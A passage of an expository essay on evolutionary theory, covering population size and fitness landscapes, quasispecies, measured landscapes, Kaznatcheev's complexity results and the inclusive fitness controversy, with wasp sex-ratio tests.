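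The probability that a mutation with an advantage of *s* reaches fixation, divided by the probability for one with an equal disadvantage, is exactly e^(2(*N*−1)*s*). For a 1 per cent difference, this ratio is about 2.7 in a population of 50 and about 21,600 in a population of 500. Suppose that harmful mutations of this size arise 100 times as often as useful ones. In the smaller population, about 38 harmful mutations then reach fixation for every useful one, and average fitness falls. In the larger population, with the same organisms and mutations, about 216 useful mutations reach fixation for every harmful one, and average fitness rises.

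Useful mutations also arise sooner in larger populations, because more births produce more mutants. If a particular mutation occurs once in ten billion births and gives a 1 per cent advantage, a copy that goes on to reach fixation will take about 500,000 generations to appear in a population of a million, but only about 500 in a population of a billion. The mutation then needs more time to spread. In very large asexual populations, however, several useful mutations may arise in different organisms before any of them has spread through the population. Their carriers then compete, and some useful mutations are lost to better ones.

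### Ways across a valley

At a local peak, any one mutation lowers fitness. A fitter genotype may exist two mutations away, but a population that only moves uphill, one mutation at a time, can't reach it by the direct route. The less fit genotypes in between form a fitness valley.

A small population can cross a shallow fitness valley by genetic drift. If the intermediate genotype is 1 per cent less fit than the peak, a single copy of it has a 1.2 per cent chance of taking over a population of 50. The next mutation on the path then increases fitness.

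Deep valleys, by contrast, can be easier for large populations to cross. Suppose that each of two mutations alone lowers fitness by 10 per cent, that both together raise it by 10 per cent, and that each occurs once in a million births. A population of 50 would need about a billion generations before one of the single mutants reached fixation. A population of 100 million can cross the valley without either single mutant reaching fixation, so its average fitness hardly drops. Selection keeps removing the single mutants while mutation keeps producing them, which leaves about 1,000 copies of each at any time. Occasionally one of them acquires the other mutation, and roughly once in 2,800 generations this produces a double mutant that takes over the population.

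A population can sometimes get around a fitness valley through mutations at another locus. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, gives an example with three loci, illustrated here with invented fitness values. Genotype *abc* has a fitness of 10 and *ABc* has 14, but *Abc* and *aBc* both have 8, so both direct routes go through a valley. If *abC* has 11, *AbC* 12 and *ABC* 13, the population can gain *C*, then *A*, then *B*, and finally lose *C*, with fitness rising at every step. This route takes four mutations instead of two, and someone who measured only the first two loci would conclude that the population was trapped.

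Neutral mutations can bring a population next to a higher fitness peak without losing fitness on the way, and a change in the environment can turn a valley into a slope. In sexual populations, a new allele can remove the old peak. In an example from Edhan and Hellman, a third allele at one locus let the population leave its local optimum. Drossel thinks a large random jump across the landscape is very unlikely to land on something fitter.

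Drift helps a population leave a peak, but the evidence is mixed on whether smaller populations therefore end up higher on rugged landscapes. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* calculated the average height that populations of different sizes reach early in adaptation, using eight landscapes that other researchers had measured in experiments. The height generally increased with population size in all eight. Two also had a clear maximum at an intermediate size, so a moderate amount of drift was better there than almost none.

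### A long-run balance between fitness and numbers

A population with drift never stays at one fitness peak permanently, though it leaves high peaks less often than low ones. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, worked out how much time a population spends at each genotype in the long run.

The result follows from the ratio of the two fixation probabilities. Suppose there are two genotypes, one fitter than the other by *s*, and mutation is equally likely in either direction. The switch to the fitter genotype is e^(2(*N*−1)*s*) times as likely as the switch back. For the two switches to happen equally often over a very long period, the population must spend e^(2(*N*−1)*s*) times as long at the fitter genotype. With many genotypes, the share of time at each is proportional to

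e^(2(*N*−1)*F*)

where *F* is the natural logarithm of its fitness. A 1 per cent difference in fitness is a difference of about 0.01 in *F*.

The formula gives the time at one genotype, but many genotypes may have the same fitness. Suppose that one genotype is the best and 1,000 others are 1 per cent less fit. Counting the time at all of them gives:

| Population size | Share of time at the best genotype |
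|---|---|
| 50 | 0.3% |
| 200 | 5% |
| 346 | 50% |
| 500 | 96% |

A population of 50 is 2.7 times as likely to have the best genotype as any particular one of the others, but there are a thousand others, so it nearly always has one of them. *Entropy* here means the logarithm of the number of genotypes at a given fitness level. *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution and the population size dependence* describes the resulting bias in evolution towards body forms and molecular shapes encoded by many different sequences.

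The same distribution describes heated matter, where particles tend towards low energy but also towards states that can arise in many ways. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* equates the logarithm of fitness with minus the energy, and population size with the inverse of temperature, so a small population behaves like a hot material. When mutation is more likely in one direction than the other, the calculation must use how often mutation alone would produce the genotypes at a level, instead of how many there are.

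*Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* gives a formula for the average long-run fitness in a related model, where organisms die and are replaced one by one. If mutation produces every fitness value between zero and some maximum equally often, the average in a population of *N* organisms is (*N* − 1)/*N* of the maximum. That is 90 per cent for ten organisms and 99 per cent for a hundred. In an infinite population, fitness only rises, and it approaches the maximum.

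If many copies of a population evolve separately under these assumptions, 2(*N* − 1) times their average log fitness, plus the entropy of their distribution over genotypes, never decreases. This sum rises until the copies follow Sella and Hirsh's distribution. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* calls its final value free fitness, after free energy in physics. In the example with 1,001 genotypes, moving from the best one to the lower level reduces the fitness term by 0.98 in a population of 50 and raises the entropy by 6.9, so most copies end up at the lower level. With 500 organisms, the fitness term would fall by 9.98, more than the entropy would rise, so most copies end up at the best genotype. Average fitness can fall while the sum rises, as it does when populations of 50 start at the best genotype.

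Simulated annealing is a computer search method based on the same physics. The program always accepts a better solution and sometimes accepts a worse one, with a probability that falls as the loss gets larger. A setting called the temperature controls how often it accepts worse solutions. The programmer starts with a high temperature, which lets the search leave poor local optima, and gradually lowers it until the program accepts almost only improvements. A population that starts small and grows would go through a similar sequence. But a programmer chooses the cooling schedule to find a good solution, while population sizes rise and fall with food, disease and weather. A population crash corresponds to reheating the search and can undo earlier progress.

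The distribution also depends on conditions that many populations do not meet. Mutations must be so rare that nearly all members share one genotype at any moment, which requires the number of sites times the mutation rate per site times the population size to be far below 1. For a bacterial gene with 1,000 sites, a mutation rate of one in ten billion and a population of 100 million, this product is 10. The landscape must also stay the same long enough for the population to approach the distribution. Valleys do not appear in the formula because they affect only how long this takes, but they can make it take far longer than any environment lasts.

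### High mutation rates favour broad peaks

When mutations are frequent, a fit genotype keeps producing mutant offspring, so its success also depends on their fitness. The chemist Manfred Eigen introduced a model of this for molecules that copy themselves. In the model, selection and mutation together maintain a cloud of related sequences around a fitness peak. Eigen called this cloud a quasispecies.

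Let *U* be the average number of mutations each time an organism copies its genome. The probability of a perfect copy is then e^(−*U*). Suppose that the best genotype leaves 10 copies per generation and every other genotype leaves 5. When the genome is long, mutations almost never restore the best genotype, so it persists only if it leaves more than 5 perfect copies, which requires 10e^(−*U*) > 5. By Drossel's formula, it makes up 81 per cent of the population when *U* is 0.1 and 21 per cent when *U* is 0.5. When *U* is above 0.69, the best genotype disappears, even in an infinite population where chance plays no part, and the population wanders away from the peak. This limit is called the error threshold. A landscape that slopes smoothly all the way down has no such threshold, and a higher mutation rate only moves the population further from the top.

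Mutations can do more damage around one peak than around another. As an invented example, suppose a virus on a narrow peak makes 12 copies of itself, and any mutation kills the copy that carries it. On a broad peak it makes 10 copies, and half of all mutations are harmless while the rest are lethal. If each copy has an average of *U* new mutations, the expected number of surviving copies is 12e^(−*U*) on the narrow peak and 10e^(−*U*/2) on the broad one.

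| Mutations per copy (*U*) | Living offspring, narrow peak | Living offspring, broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.36 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 6.1 |

At low mutation rates the virus on the narrow peak takes over, and at rates above about 0.36 the virus on the broad peak does. Drossel reports the same switch in a model with a high, narrow peak and a slightly lower, broader one. Selection still acts on reproductive success, but the outcome depends on how fast a genotype and its mutants grow together, so the genotype with the highest fitness can be outcompeted.

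In 2001 Claus Wilke and colleagues tested this prediction with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for processing time. As they raised the mutation rate, programs that copied themselves more slowly but tolerated mutations better began to outcompete faster ones, a result the researchers called "survival of the flattest".

Most organisms have much lower mutation rates than these examples need. According to Drossel, the rate rarely goes far above one mutation per generation in the coding parts of the genome, and is often far lower. Some RNA viruses are close to the limit, since tripling their mutation rate kills them. Fruit flies can survive heavy artificial mutation in the laboratory, but they then compete poorly with normal flies.

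### A landscape with 514 peaks

Wright feared that populations would get trapped on low peaks in the fitness landscape. For decades nobody could check whether this happens in real landscapes, because that requires measuring the fitness of every combination of mutations, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of mutations. The experiments that Kaznatcheev reviewed in 2013 mostly covered four or five loci.

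Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured a far larger fitness landscape. They studied the *Escherichia coli* gene for dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Mutations at three of the enzyme's amino acids often make the bacteria resistant. Nine DNA letters code for these three amino acids, which gives 4^9 = 262,144 possible versions of the gene. The team used gene editing to produce nearly all of them in living bacteria. They grew the mixture in six parallel cultures with a dose of trimethoprim that halves growth, and sequenced the gene before and after to see which versions had become more common. This gave them the fitness of 99.7 per cent of the versions.

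About 93 per cent of the versions did not work at all. Papkou and colleagues studied the landscape formed by the working versions and the broken ones next to them, 135,178 in total. It had 514 peaks, about as many as one would expect if fitness were assigned at random, and the peaks were scattered as widely as randomly chosen genotypes. At 408 of the peaks, the bacteria were less fit than the original strain, and only 74 peaks counted as high.

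In computer simulations on the measured landscape, more than 75 per cent of populations reached a high peak. Only 14 per cent would have done so if evolution had ended at a random peak. High peaks were reached more often because they had far larger basins of attraction. A peak's basin of attraction here means all genotypes from which a path of ever-increasing fitness leads to it.

| Peaks | Number | Median size of the basin |
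|---|---|---|
| Low | 408 | 28 genotypes (0.02%) |
| Intermediate | 33 | 7,667 genotypes (5.7%) |
| High | 74 (one overlaps the intermediate fitness range) | 93,597 genotypes (69%) |

The basins overlap, and 104,496 genotypes lie in the basins of all the high peaks. A population that starts at one of these genotypes can reach any high peak, and the order in which mutations happen to occur determines which one it reaches. Its final fitness is therefore high on average, but the particular peak is hard to predict.

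The routes were also short. The shortest path to a high peak that rose in fitness at every step took 6.65 mutations on average, compared with 6.06 if there had been no obstacles. The share of the most direct paths to a peak that rose at every step fell with distance, from 86 per cent at two mutations away to 21 per cent at five and 1 per cent at nine. But there are so many direct paths between distant genotypes that a small fraction is enough to provide a route.

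Results from one gene and one antibiotic cannot show whether fitness landscapes are generally like this. The team chose three positions where useful mutations were known to occur and simulated the populations that climbed the landscape. In Quanta Magazine's *Evolving bacteria can evade barriers to peak fitness* (2023), the ecologist James O'Dwyer noted that nobody could have assumed the highest peaks would attract most genotypes.

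A second large landscape is also very rugged. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* covers 17,765 versions of a DNA site where a protein called TetR attaches and switches off genes. Height in this landscape is how strongly the genes are switched off, which is not the same as fitness. The landscape has 2,092 peaks, and only 58 of them are higher than the natural version.

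A population may miss the highest peak even when a rising path leads to it. *Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* models bacteria in which resistance to a drug slows growth when the drug is absent. Within a range of drug concentrations where some mutants are fitter than the original strain, rising paths lead from that strain to every peak. At intermediate concentrations there are many peaks, and populations often end up at a lower one.

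### Bacteria that are still improving

Experiments can also follow a real population and measure how much its fitness increases. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day his laboratory moves a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid with a small amount of glucose, and the bacteria double between six and seven times before the food runs out. The researchers regularly freeze samples, so they can later thaw the ancestors, grow them in the same flask as their descendants, and see which increase faster.

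Fitness rose quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Michael Wiser and colleagues reported in 2013 that it was still rising after 50,000 generations. A power law, a curve that rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit, fitted their measurements better than a curve that levels off. Lenski and colleagues found in 2015 that this remained true over another 10,000 generations.

Suppose, for example, that fitness relative to the ancestor is (1 + 0.005*t*)^0.1 after *t* generations. It reaches 1.27 after 2,000 generations, 1.48 after 10,000 and 1.74 after 50,000. Doubling the ancestor's fitness would take more than 200,000 generations. Fitness may still have a limit despite the better fit, because a curve with a very distant limit could look the same so far.

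The bacteria have lived in nearly constant conditions, so their long climb is hard to reconcile with the assumption that populations quickly reach a peak and stay there. Kaznatcheev also considers the possibility that the populations reached several peaks and crossed small valleys between measurements. The number of mutations involved is uncertain too, and he cites Lenski's estimate that as few as 100 useful point mutations reached fixation in the first 20,000 generations.

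### When even a local peak is too far away

Wright assumed that selection easily carries a population to the nearest peak. In *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), Kaznatcheev argues that on some landscapes selection can't do so in any feasible time. A summary in the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* describes the way up as a maze in which every step leads upwards.

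A landscape with three loci shows how a climb can become long. Give the eight genotypes these fitness values:

| Genotype | 000 | 100 | 110 | 010 | 011 | 111 | 101 | 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Suppose the eight genotypes at three loci are ranked by fitness so that each differs from the next at one locus, and the only peak is 001. A population at 000 could reach the peak with one mutation, but if it happens to take the smallest available gain each time, it needs seven mutations and visits all eight genotypes. With 20 loci, the same construction allows a climb of more than a million steps, and each additional locus roughly doubles the length.

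A population that always takes the largest gain climbs this landscape easily, since it goes straight from 000 to 001. Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper, the forerunner of the 2019 one, shows that on some landscapes no rule for choosing among fitter mutants avoids a long climb. It uses the NK model, a standard model of rugged landscapes, in which a genotype's fitness is the sum of contributions from *n* loci and each contribution depends on the allele at that locus and at *K* others. When *K* is 0, the loci don't interact, and any climb reaches the top within *n* steps. When *K* is 2 or more, there are landscapes and starting genotypes from which every rising path to a peak is exponentially long, taking at least 2^(*cn*) steps, where *c* is a fixed positive number.

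Kaznatcheev proves that finding a local peak in the NK model is as hard as any problem in PLS (polynomial local search), the class of problems in which a computer can quickly check whether a solution has a better neighbour. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all of these problems in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If they are right, no evolutionary process that a computer could simulate efficiently will quickly find a peak on every such landscape, whether or not the population recombines or moves downhill by drift.

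Landscapes with a single peak can also be hard to climb. Kaznatcheev adapts a theorem about algorithms to show that on some of them, a population that moves to a randomly chosen fitter neighbour will almost certainly need a number of steps that grows faster than any power of *n*. Yet a rising path of at most *n* steps leads to the peak from every genotype. The population misses this path because nothing about the next step indicates which gains lead to it.

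Sparse interactions can also make long climbs unavoidable. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, build a landscape from a chain of small groups with eight loci each. Its loci fit into a row of overlapping sets of at most four, with each interaction inside one set and each locus appearing only in consecutive sets. Every climb from a certain starting genotype is still exponentially long. If the interactions between pairs of loci form a tree, with no closed loops, no climb takes more than *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps. Kaznatcheev and Volgering conjecture that long climbs become avoidable when the overlapping sets have at most three loci.

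These worst-case results show that hard landscapes exist, but do not establish that real ones are hard. Biologists who use the NK model usually draw the fitness contributions at random, and climbs on the resulting landscapes tend to be short. In the extreme case where every locus interacts with every other, the average number of steps is, according to Drossel, proportional to the logarithm of *n*. Such populations reach a peak quickly, but its fitness is low. If fitness runs from 0 to 1 with an average of 0.5, a typical peak is at about 0.70 with 10 loci and only 0.53 with 1,000. The landscape that Papkou and colleagues measured was not hard in Kaznatcheev's sense, but with only nine sites it could hardly have been, because exponential growth matters only when there are many sites.

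Kaznatcheev also assumes that the landscape stays fixed and that a genotype's fitness does not depend on how common it is. He uses the fixed landscape to argue against the idea of peaks, because if a population needs an enormous number of generations to reach one, its environment will change before it gets there. He suggests that biologists describe organisms as "adapting to" their surroundings rather than "adapted for" them. The Oxford summary links the 2019 argument to Lenski's experiment because, on a hard landscape, the advantage of each new mutation would shrink slowly, as a power law, which is consistent with the measurements. But ordinary diminishing returns on a landscape with a reachable peak could produce similar data for a long time, so the experiment does not show that its landscape is hard.

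A population can be a million mutations from the nearest peak and still have nearly all the fitness that the peak would give it, if the large gains came early. If the peak is twice as fit as the starting genotype and the climb takes a million steps, the average gain per step is less than one part in a million. With 2^50 steps, the average gain is less than one part in a thousand trillion, and drift would overwhelm selection for gains of that size in any population of fewer than several hundred trillion organisms.

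## Whether organisms behave as if they maximize inclusive fitness

Organisms can have good eyes, wings and nests even when their population is far from any fitness peak. Biologists who study behaviour therefore tend to ask about the organism instead of the population. They ask whether selection produces animals and plants that look designed to maximize some quantity, and if so, which one.

A worker honeybee feeds and guards the queen's brood and usually leaves no offspring of its own, so it does not behave as if it maximizes its number of offspring, the obvious measure of fitness. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed replacing that measure with inclusive fitness, which combines an organism's own reproduction with the help it gives relatives. Helping relatives can pass on an organism's alleles because relatives carry copies of many of them.

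### Hamilton's accounting

To calculate an organism's inclusive fitness, Hamilton starts with the number of adult offspring it raises and removes the effects of its neighbours' behaviour, whether helpful or harmful. He then adds the organism's own effects on its neighbours' offspring numbers, each multiplied by its relatedness to that neighbour. Relatedness measures how much more genetically alike two organisms are than random members of the population. It is 1 between clones, ½ between full siblings, ¼ between half-siblings, ⅛ between cousins and 0 between strangers.

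Suppose the average bird in a population raises 4 young. One bird helps her full sister more than the average bird would, so she raises 1 fewer young of her own and her sister raises 3 more. Her sister helps her in the same way, so the bird raises 4 − 1 + 3 = 6 young. Stripping removes the 3 that her sister's extra help made possible, which leaves 3. Adding half of the 3 extra young that she helped her sister raise gives an inclusive fitness of 3 + 1.5 = 4.5.

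The average of 4 includes whatever help a typical bird receives, and the calculation leaves that help in. Wild and West (2026) insist on this point in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*. On their reading, Hamilton removes only the effects of neighbours that deviate from average behaviour, and treats help or competition that every member of the population meets as part of the background.

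### Hamilton's rule

The rule that made the idea famous tells when an allele for costly help will spread. A two-member version of a model in Levin and Grafen (2019), *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, shows where it comes from. Haploid organisms interact in pairs. An altruist gives up *c* offspring, and its partner gains *b*. With probability *r* the partner carries the same allele because the two are related, and otherwise it is a random member of the population, where altruists have a share of *p*. An altruist's partner is therefore an altruist with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and a non-altruist's partner with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. If everyone would otherwise have *w* offspring, the averages are

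altruist: *w* − *c* + *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*]

non-altruist: *w* + *b*(1 − *r*)*p*

The difference is *rb* − *c*, however common altruists are, so altruism spreads when *rb* > *c*.

This derivation counts the help each organism receives, a method biologists call neighbour-modulated fitness. Inclusive fitness instead counts the help each organism gives, which leads directly to *rb* − *c* because the altruist loses *c* and is credited with *r* times *b*. Either method works as long as the two are not mixed.

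If helping a full sibling has a benefit of 3 and a cost of 2, the correct test compares ½ × 3 = 1.5 with 2 and rejects the act. A faulty test, based on a definition that the biologist E. O. Wilson gave in 1975, doesn't subtract the offspring that an individual has because others helped it. Half of a carrier's siblings also carry the allele and help it, so its own offspring number changes by 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The faulty test adds another 1.5 for the help the carrier gives, gets +1, and accepts the act. It counts the extra offspring twice, once for the sibling that raised them and once for the sibling that helped, so in effect it compares 3 with 2. But carriers leave half an offspring fewer than non-carriers, so the allele declines. Alan Grafen pointed out the error in 1982.

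Each such act would have added one offspring to the population's total, yet selection still removes the behavior. The quantity that Hamilton's organisms appear to maximize is therefore not the population's mean fitness.

Wild and West work through a case where mean fitness is always 1, because every group has a fixed number of places for adults. Asexual offspring either stay where they were born or leave, at a risk *μ* of dying on the way. If nobody leaves yet, an offspring that does so reduces its own chance of getting a place by a fraction *μ* and makes room for groupmates related to it by *r*. Selection favours leaving when *r* > *μ*. In groups that no outsider has joined for a long time, *r* is close to 1, so selection favours some dispersal even if most of those that leave die.

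### The maximizing individual

Hamilton's rule is about one allele. A claim about whole organisms must connect changes in allele frequencies to an imagined individual that picks the best available option. Grafen has spent much of his career working on this connection, in what he calls the formal Darwinism project.

Grafen proves links between the Price equation, applied to allele frequencies, and an optimization problem with a set of available phenotypes and a maximand, the quantity to be made as large as possible. If every organism has the best available phenotype, selection changes no allele frequency, and no available alternative would spread. If organisms differ in how much of the maximand they achieve, each allele's frequency changes according to the allele's covariance with the maximand. Conversely, if selection changes no allele frequency and no available alternative would spread,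 every organism has a phenotype that solves the optimization problem. These results allow for complicated genetics and uncertain environments, though Grafen's proof for inclusive fitness does not allow for frequency dependence. The results also do not imply that a population will ever reach the optimal state.

Iritani and West (2025), in *Using inclusive fitness and eco-evolutionary theory to model cultural evolution*, give two conditions for a quantity that organisms behave as if they maximize. Selection must favour genes that increase it, and the organism's own traits must determine it. Offspring number predicts allele frequencies at least as well as inclusive fitness does, but it fails the second condition wherever neighbours affect reproduction. A bird whose sister is generous raises more young, for example, but she cannot make her sister generous. Levin and Grafen compare offspring number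 to belonging to a group of four, which no animal can bring about alone, although it can be more or less ready to join groups.

Population geneticists object that selection may not produce the fittest phenotype. That phenotype may need a genotype that sexual inheritance keeps breaking up, as with heterozygote advantage, or one that the available alleles cannot form. Most behavioural ecologists assume that these genetic details rarely matter, which Grafen named the phenotypic gambit. Van Cleve thinks that focusing only on selection is harder to defend now that biologists have genomic data for many species.

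Another objection is that selection can favor different outcomes for different genes in the same organism, as meiotic drivers show. *The gene's-eye view, major transitions and the formal darwinism project* (2014) therefore proposes treating genes as the maximizers. On that view, an organism has adaptations of its own only to the extent that selection favors the same outcomes for its genes. Levin and Grafen accept that conflict within the genome can move organisms away from the optimum, but they expect most genes to benefit from suppressing the few that spread at the others' expense.

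### When effects do not add up

The most heated dispute concerns additivity, the assumption that each social act adds or subtracts a fixed number of offspring regardless of what else happens. In 2010, Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Wilson, who had once promoted Hamilton's theory, questioned its value in *Nature*. Woodford (2019) reports in *Evaluating inclusive fitness* that 137 biologists signed one of the replies.

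Hamilton's rule in its simple form can give the wrong prediction, as a small game shows. An animal that cooperates has 1 fewer offspring, and its partner has 1 more. If both cooperate, each gains 2 more, as when two hunters bring down prey that neither could catch alone. Partners are related by ½. The rule gives ½ × 1 − 1 = −0.5, so cooperation should not spread. But a rare cooperator meets another cooperator half the time and then gains 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. The other half of the time it loses 1. It gains 0.5 on average, so cooperation spreads.

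The simple rule fails because it leaves out the bonus. The bonus is hard to credit to either animal, since both caused it and Hamilton's definition does not say how to divide it. The rule does hold without exception if *b* and *c* are redefined as regression coefficients, which are statistical averages taken over the whole population. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, compares this version to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election by winning more than 269 electoral votes. The redefined rule is true and useful for sorting explanations, but anyone with enough information to apply it already knows the result.

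Birch's own solution is to treat inclusive fitness as an approximation for mutations with small effects. Suppose that nobody in the game cooperates, and a mutant appears that cooperates on 1 per cent of occasions. It loses 0.01 by cooperating and gains 0.005 on average from its partner's cooperation. The bonus requires both to cooperate on the same occasion. Two carriers do this once in 10,000 occasions, so the bonus adds 0.0001. The total is −0.0049, and selection removes the mutant, as the simple rule predicts. Theorists call selection among such nearly identical types δ-weak selection.

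The accuracy of the approximation depends on how large mutations usually are. Hamilton followed Fisher, who argued that selection builds complex organs from very small changes. Fisher compared an organism to a microscope that is slightly out of focus. A tiny random turn of the knob improves the focus half the time, while a large turn will probably overshoot. Birch notes H. Allen Orr's later finding that the steps are typically larger than Fisher thought while a population is far from its optimum, and shrink as it gets closer. In the game above, a mutant that cooperates more than half the time spreads. One large mutation can therefore establish cooperation where small ones cannot, and the approximation is then wrong about whether cooperation evolves.

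Birch thinks only inclusive fitness provides a consistent standard of improvement as selection slowly refines a complex trait. He imagines selection shaping a social strategy in stages. Selection first improves what animals do for themselves, then makes them more helpful to relatives, and later reduces the number of offspring they lose by helping. The successful mutants are an improvement in inclusive fitness at every stage. In the middle stage, however, they have fewer offspring because of their own behaviour, so they would be a change for the worse if measured by offspring number. Birch stresses that having a standard of improvement does not show that improvement happens, let alone that it continues to an optimum.

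Levin and Grafen adopt this position and add a practical argument. In the field, biologists can usually see who helps whom and count the young, but they seldom know which animals carry an allele for helping. They can estimate *c* and *b* by comparing helpers and recipients with uninvolved animals, and get *r* from a family tree. To use offspring number instead, they would have to average over all carriers of the allele, including those that never had a chance to help. Levin and Grafen also warn that the effects may not be additive if interacting relatives often deviate from normal behaviour on the same occasion. They suspect that this is most likely in bacteria, where a single gene can control a behaviour.

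Two earlier mathematical studies had looked for inclusive-fitness maximization and found that organisms maximized average offspring number instead. Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, re-examined both. The earlier studies had calculated inclusive fitness by adding the partner's whole payoff, weighted by relatedness, but Hamilton counts only the part that the actor causes. If inclusive fitness is calculated Hamilton's way and organisms can mix strategies in any proportion, each individual maximizes its inclusive fitness at equilibrium, given the behaviour of the rest of the population. An evolutionarily stable strategy is the same sort of maximum.

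### Folk inclusive fitness

Some biologists accept that organisms maximize something like inclusive fitness but object to subtracting the offspring an organism owes to others' help. A queen honeybee cannot raise a brood without her workers. Subtracting the offspring she owes to them would leave her with none, which would make it hard to explain why selection ever favours being a queen. In *Organisms aim to maximize inclusive fitness in order to pass genes* (2019), the biologist Michael Jennions argues that nobody can understand a queen's body and behaviour without considering the help she gets.

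In *The Strategic Reference Gene*, Fromhage and Jennions (2018) therefore defend the version of inclusive fitness that many biologists already use informally. This "folk inclusive fitness" is the number of offspring an organism actually has, with none subtracted, plus its effects on relatives, weighted by relatedness. A University of Jyväskylä summary reports that, according to their mathematics and simulations, the old objections disappear when one considers the combined effects of many genes instead of a single gene.

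Uncorrected, this is the sum that produced the error with full siblings. Fromhage and Jennions know this and correct for it by comparing the organism's total with what it would have been if that organism alone had not acted. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 2, the altruist's total changes by −2 + 1.5 + 1.5 = +1. If it had kept the same siblings but not helped, its total would have changed by +1.5, from the help it received. The act therefore makes a difference of −0.5 and fails the corrected test.

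Wild and West reply that the problem with queens never existed. They consider a species that breeds in pairs, where one member reproduces, the other must help, and together they raise 2 young. Full stripping gives a breeder nothing and a helper 2*r*, which implies that every animal should prefer to help. If one strips only deviations from the average, an animal that switches from breeding to helping loses 2 and gains 2*r*, so it should prefer to breed unless its partner is a clone. Applying the same calculation to a termite colony with a million workers, they put a worker's inclusive fitness at less than 0.0001 per cent of the queen's.

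Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues (2024), in *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution*, imagine a parent who can save only one of two drowning children, one whom the parent raised alone and one whom the parent raised with help. Full stripping would make the helped child worthless to the parent, which is absurd. Wild and West treat this puzzle in the same way as the previous one. They argue that both children already exist when the parent chooses, so the past help belongs to the background and the children count equally.

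Wild and West also argue that folk inclusive fitness meets neither condition for a maximand. The organism does not control it, because it rises whenever a relative becomes more generous. Selection does not always favour what increases it, as the sibling example shows. The correction repairs the prediction only by subtracting what the folk measure should not have counted, and nobody has proved that it always subtracts exactly the right amount. Fromhage and Jennions had also suggested that double counting is negligible for an allele that rarely affects behaviour. Wild and West point out that even if such an allele is rare in the population, it can be common among an actor's siblings, whose help the folk measure counts twice.

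Wild and West make the stronger case about double counting, but they are less convincing when they call the original complaint a misunderstanding. Hamilton's own definition counts the fitness an organism would have "if not exposed to any of the harms or benefits of that environment". Birch, who is sympathetic to Hamilton, also wrote that a queen's larvae should be credited to the workers who rear them. In 2021, Levin and Grafen proposed measuring effects against average behaviour, and presented this as a correction to Hamilton's wording. The sensible reading matches how theorists have long modelled dispersal and sex ratios, but a reader of Hamilton's definition could easily miss it.

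The two sides still disagree about whether the organism must control the whole quantity being maximized, or only the difference its own action makes. Field studies of helping cannot settle this, because both sides predict the same behaviour in the sibling example.

### Sex ratios in wasps

The share of sons in a brood provides a sharper test of the optimizing approach because biologists can count it. In 1967 Hamilton considered insects whose young mate where they hatch and whose mated daughters then fly off to lay eggs elsewhere. If a single mother lays all the eggs in one place, her sons compete only with each other for their own sisters, so any sons beyond the number needed to mate with her daughters are wasted. If many mothers share the place, an extra son mostly takes matings from other mothers' sons.

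Suppose *n* mothers lay equally many eggs in one place. One of them produces a share *s* of sons, and the others produce a share *S*. Her success is the number of daughters she sends out plus the number of daughters, her own or others', that her sons mate with:

(1 − *s*) + [*s* / (*s* + (*n* − 1)*S*)] × [(1 − *s*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *S*)]

At the evolutionarily stable share, a mother who does what the others do cannot gain by a small change in *s*. Setting the slope to zero at *s* = *S* gives (*n* − 1)(1 − *S*) = (*n* + 1)*S*, and so

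*S* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n*)

Male wasps develop from unfertilized eggs, so a mother can choose the sex of each offspring by fertilizing the egg or not. When brothers mate with sisters, this kind of inheritance also makes mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons, which slightly lowers the best share of sons, to (*n* − 1)(2*n* − 1) / [*n*(4*n* − 1)].

| Mothers sharing a site | Share of sons, simple formula | Share of sons, adjusted for wasps |
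|---|---|---|
| 1 | as few as possible | as few as possible |
| 2 | 25% | 21% |
| 3 | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% |
| 10 | 45% | 44% |

The population would grow faster with fewer sons. If each of ten mothers lays 100 eggs, the adjusted formula gives 44 sons and 56 daughters per mother. If each mother had only 10 sons, she would have 90 daughters, and the sons could probably still mate with all the daughters. But any mother who then produced extra sons would gain at the expense of the others.

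John Werren tested these predictions in the early 1980s with *Nasonia vitripennis*, a small wasp that lays eggs on fly pupae. When a female lays alone on a pupa, only about a tenth of her offspring are sons, and the share rises towards a half as more females lay together. Werren also tested a less obvious prediction, about a female that lays on a pupa where another has already laid. The same reasoning, without the adjustment for inheritance, gives the best proportion of sons for her to produce. If a tenth of the earlier eggs are sons, about 22 per cent of hers should be sons when she lays as many eggs as the first female, and 35 per cent when she lays half as many. When she lays a tenth as many, all of them should be sons, because they can mate with the first female's many daughters. The measured share of sons fell as the relative size of the later brood increased, roughly along the predicted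 curve, although individual broods scattered widely around it.

These results count against defining inclusive fitness by stripping out every effect of other individuals. Wild and West note that a son's value can't be calculated without the effects of other mothers, because his chances of mating depend on how many rivals they produce. The results fit the sensible reading of inclusive fitness and a plain count of grandchildren equally well, since both lead to the same formulas.

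### Adaptive stories and how to test them

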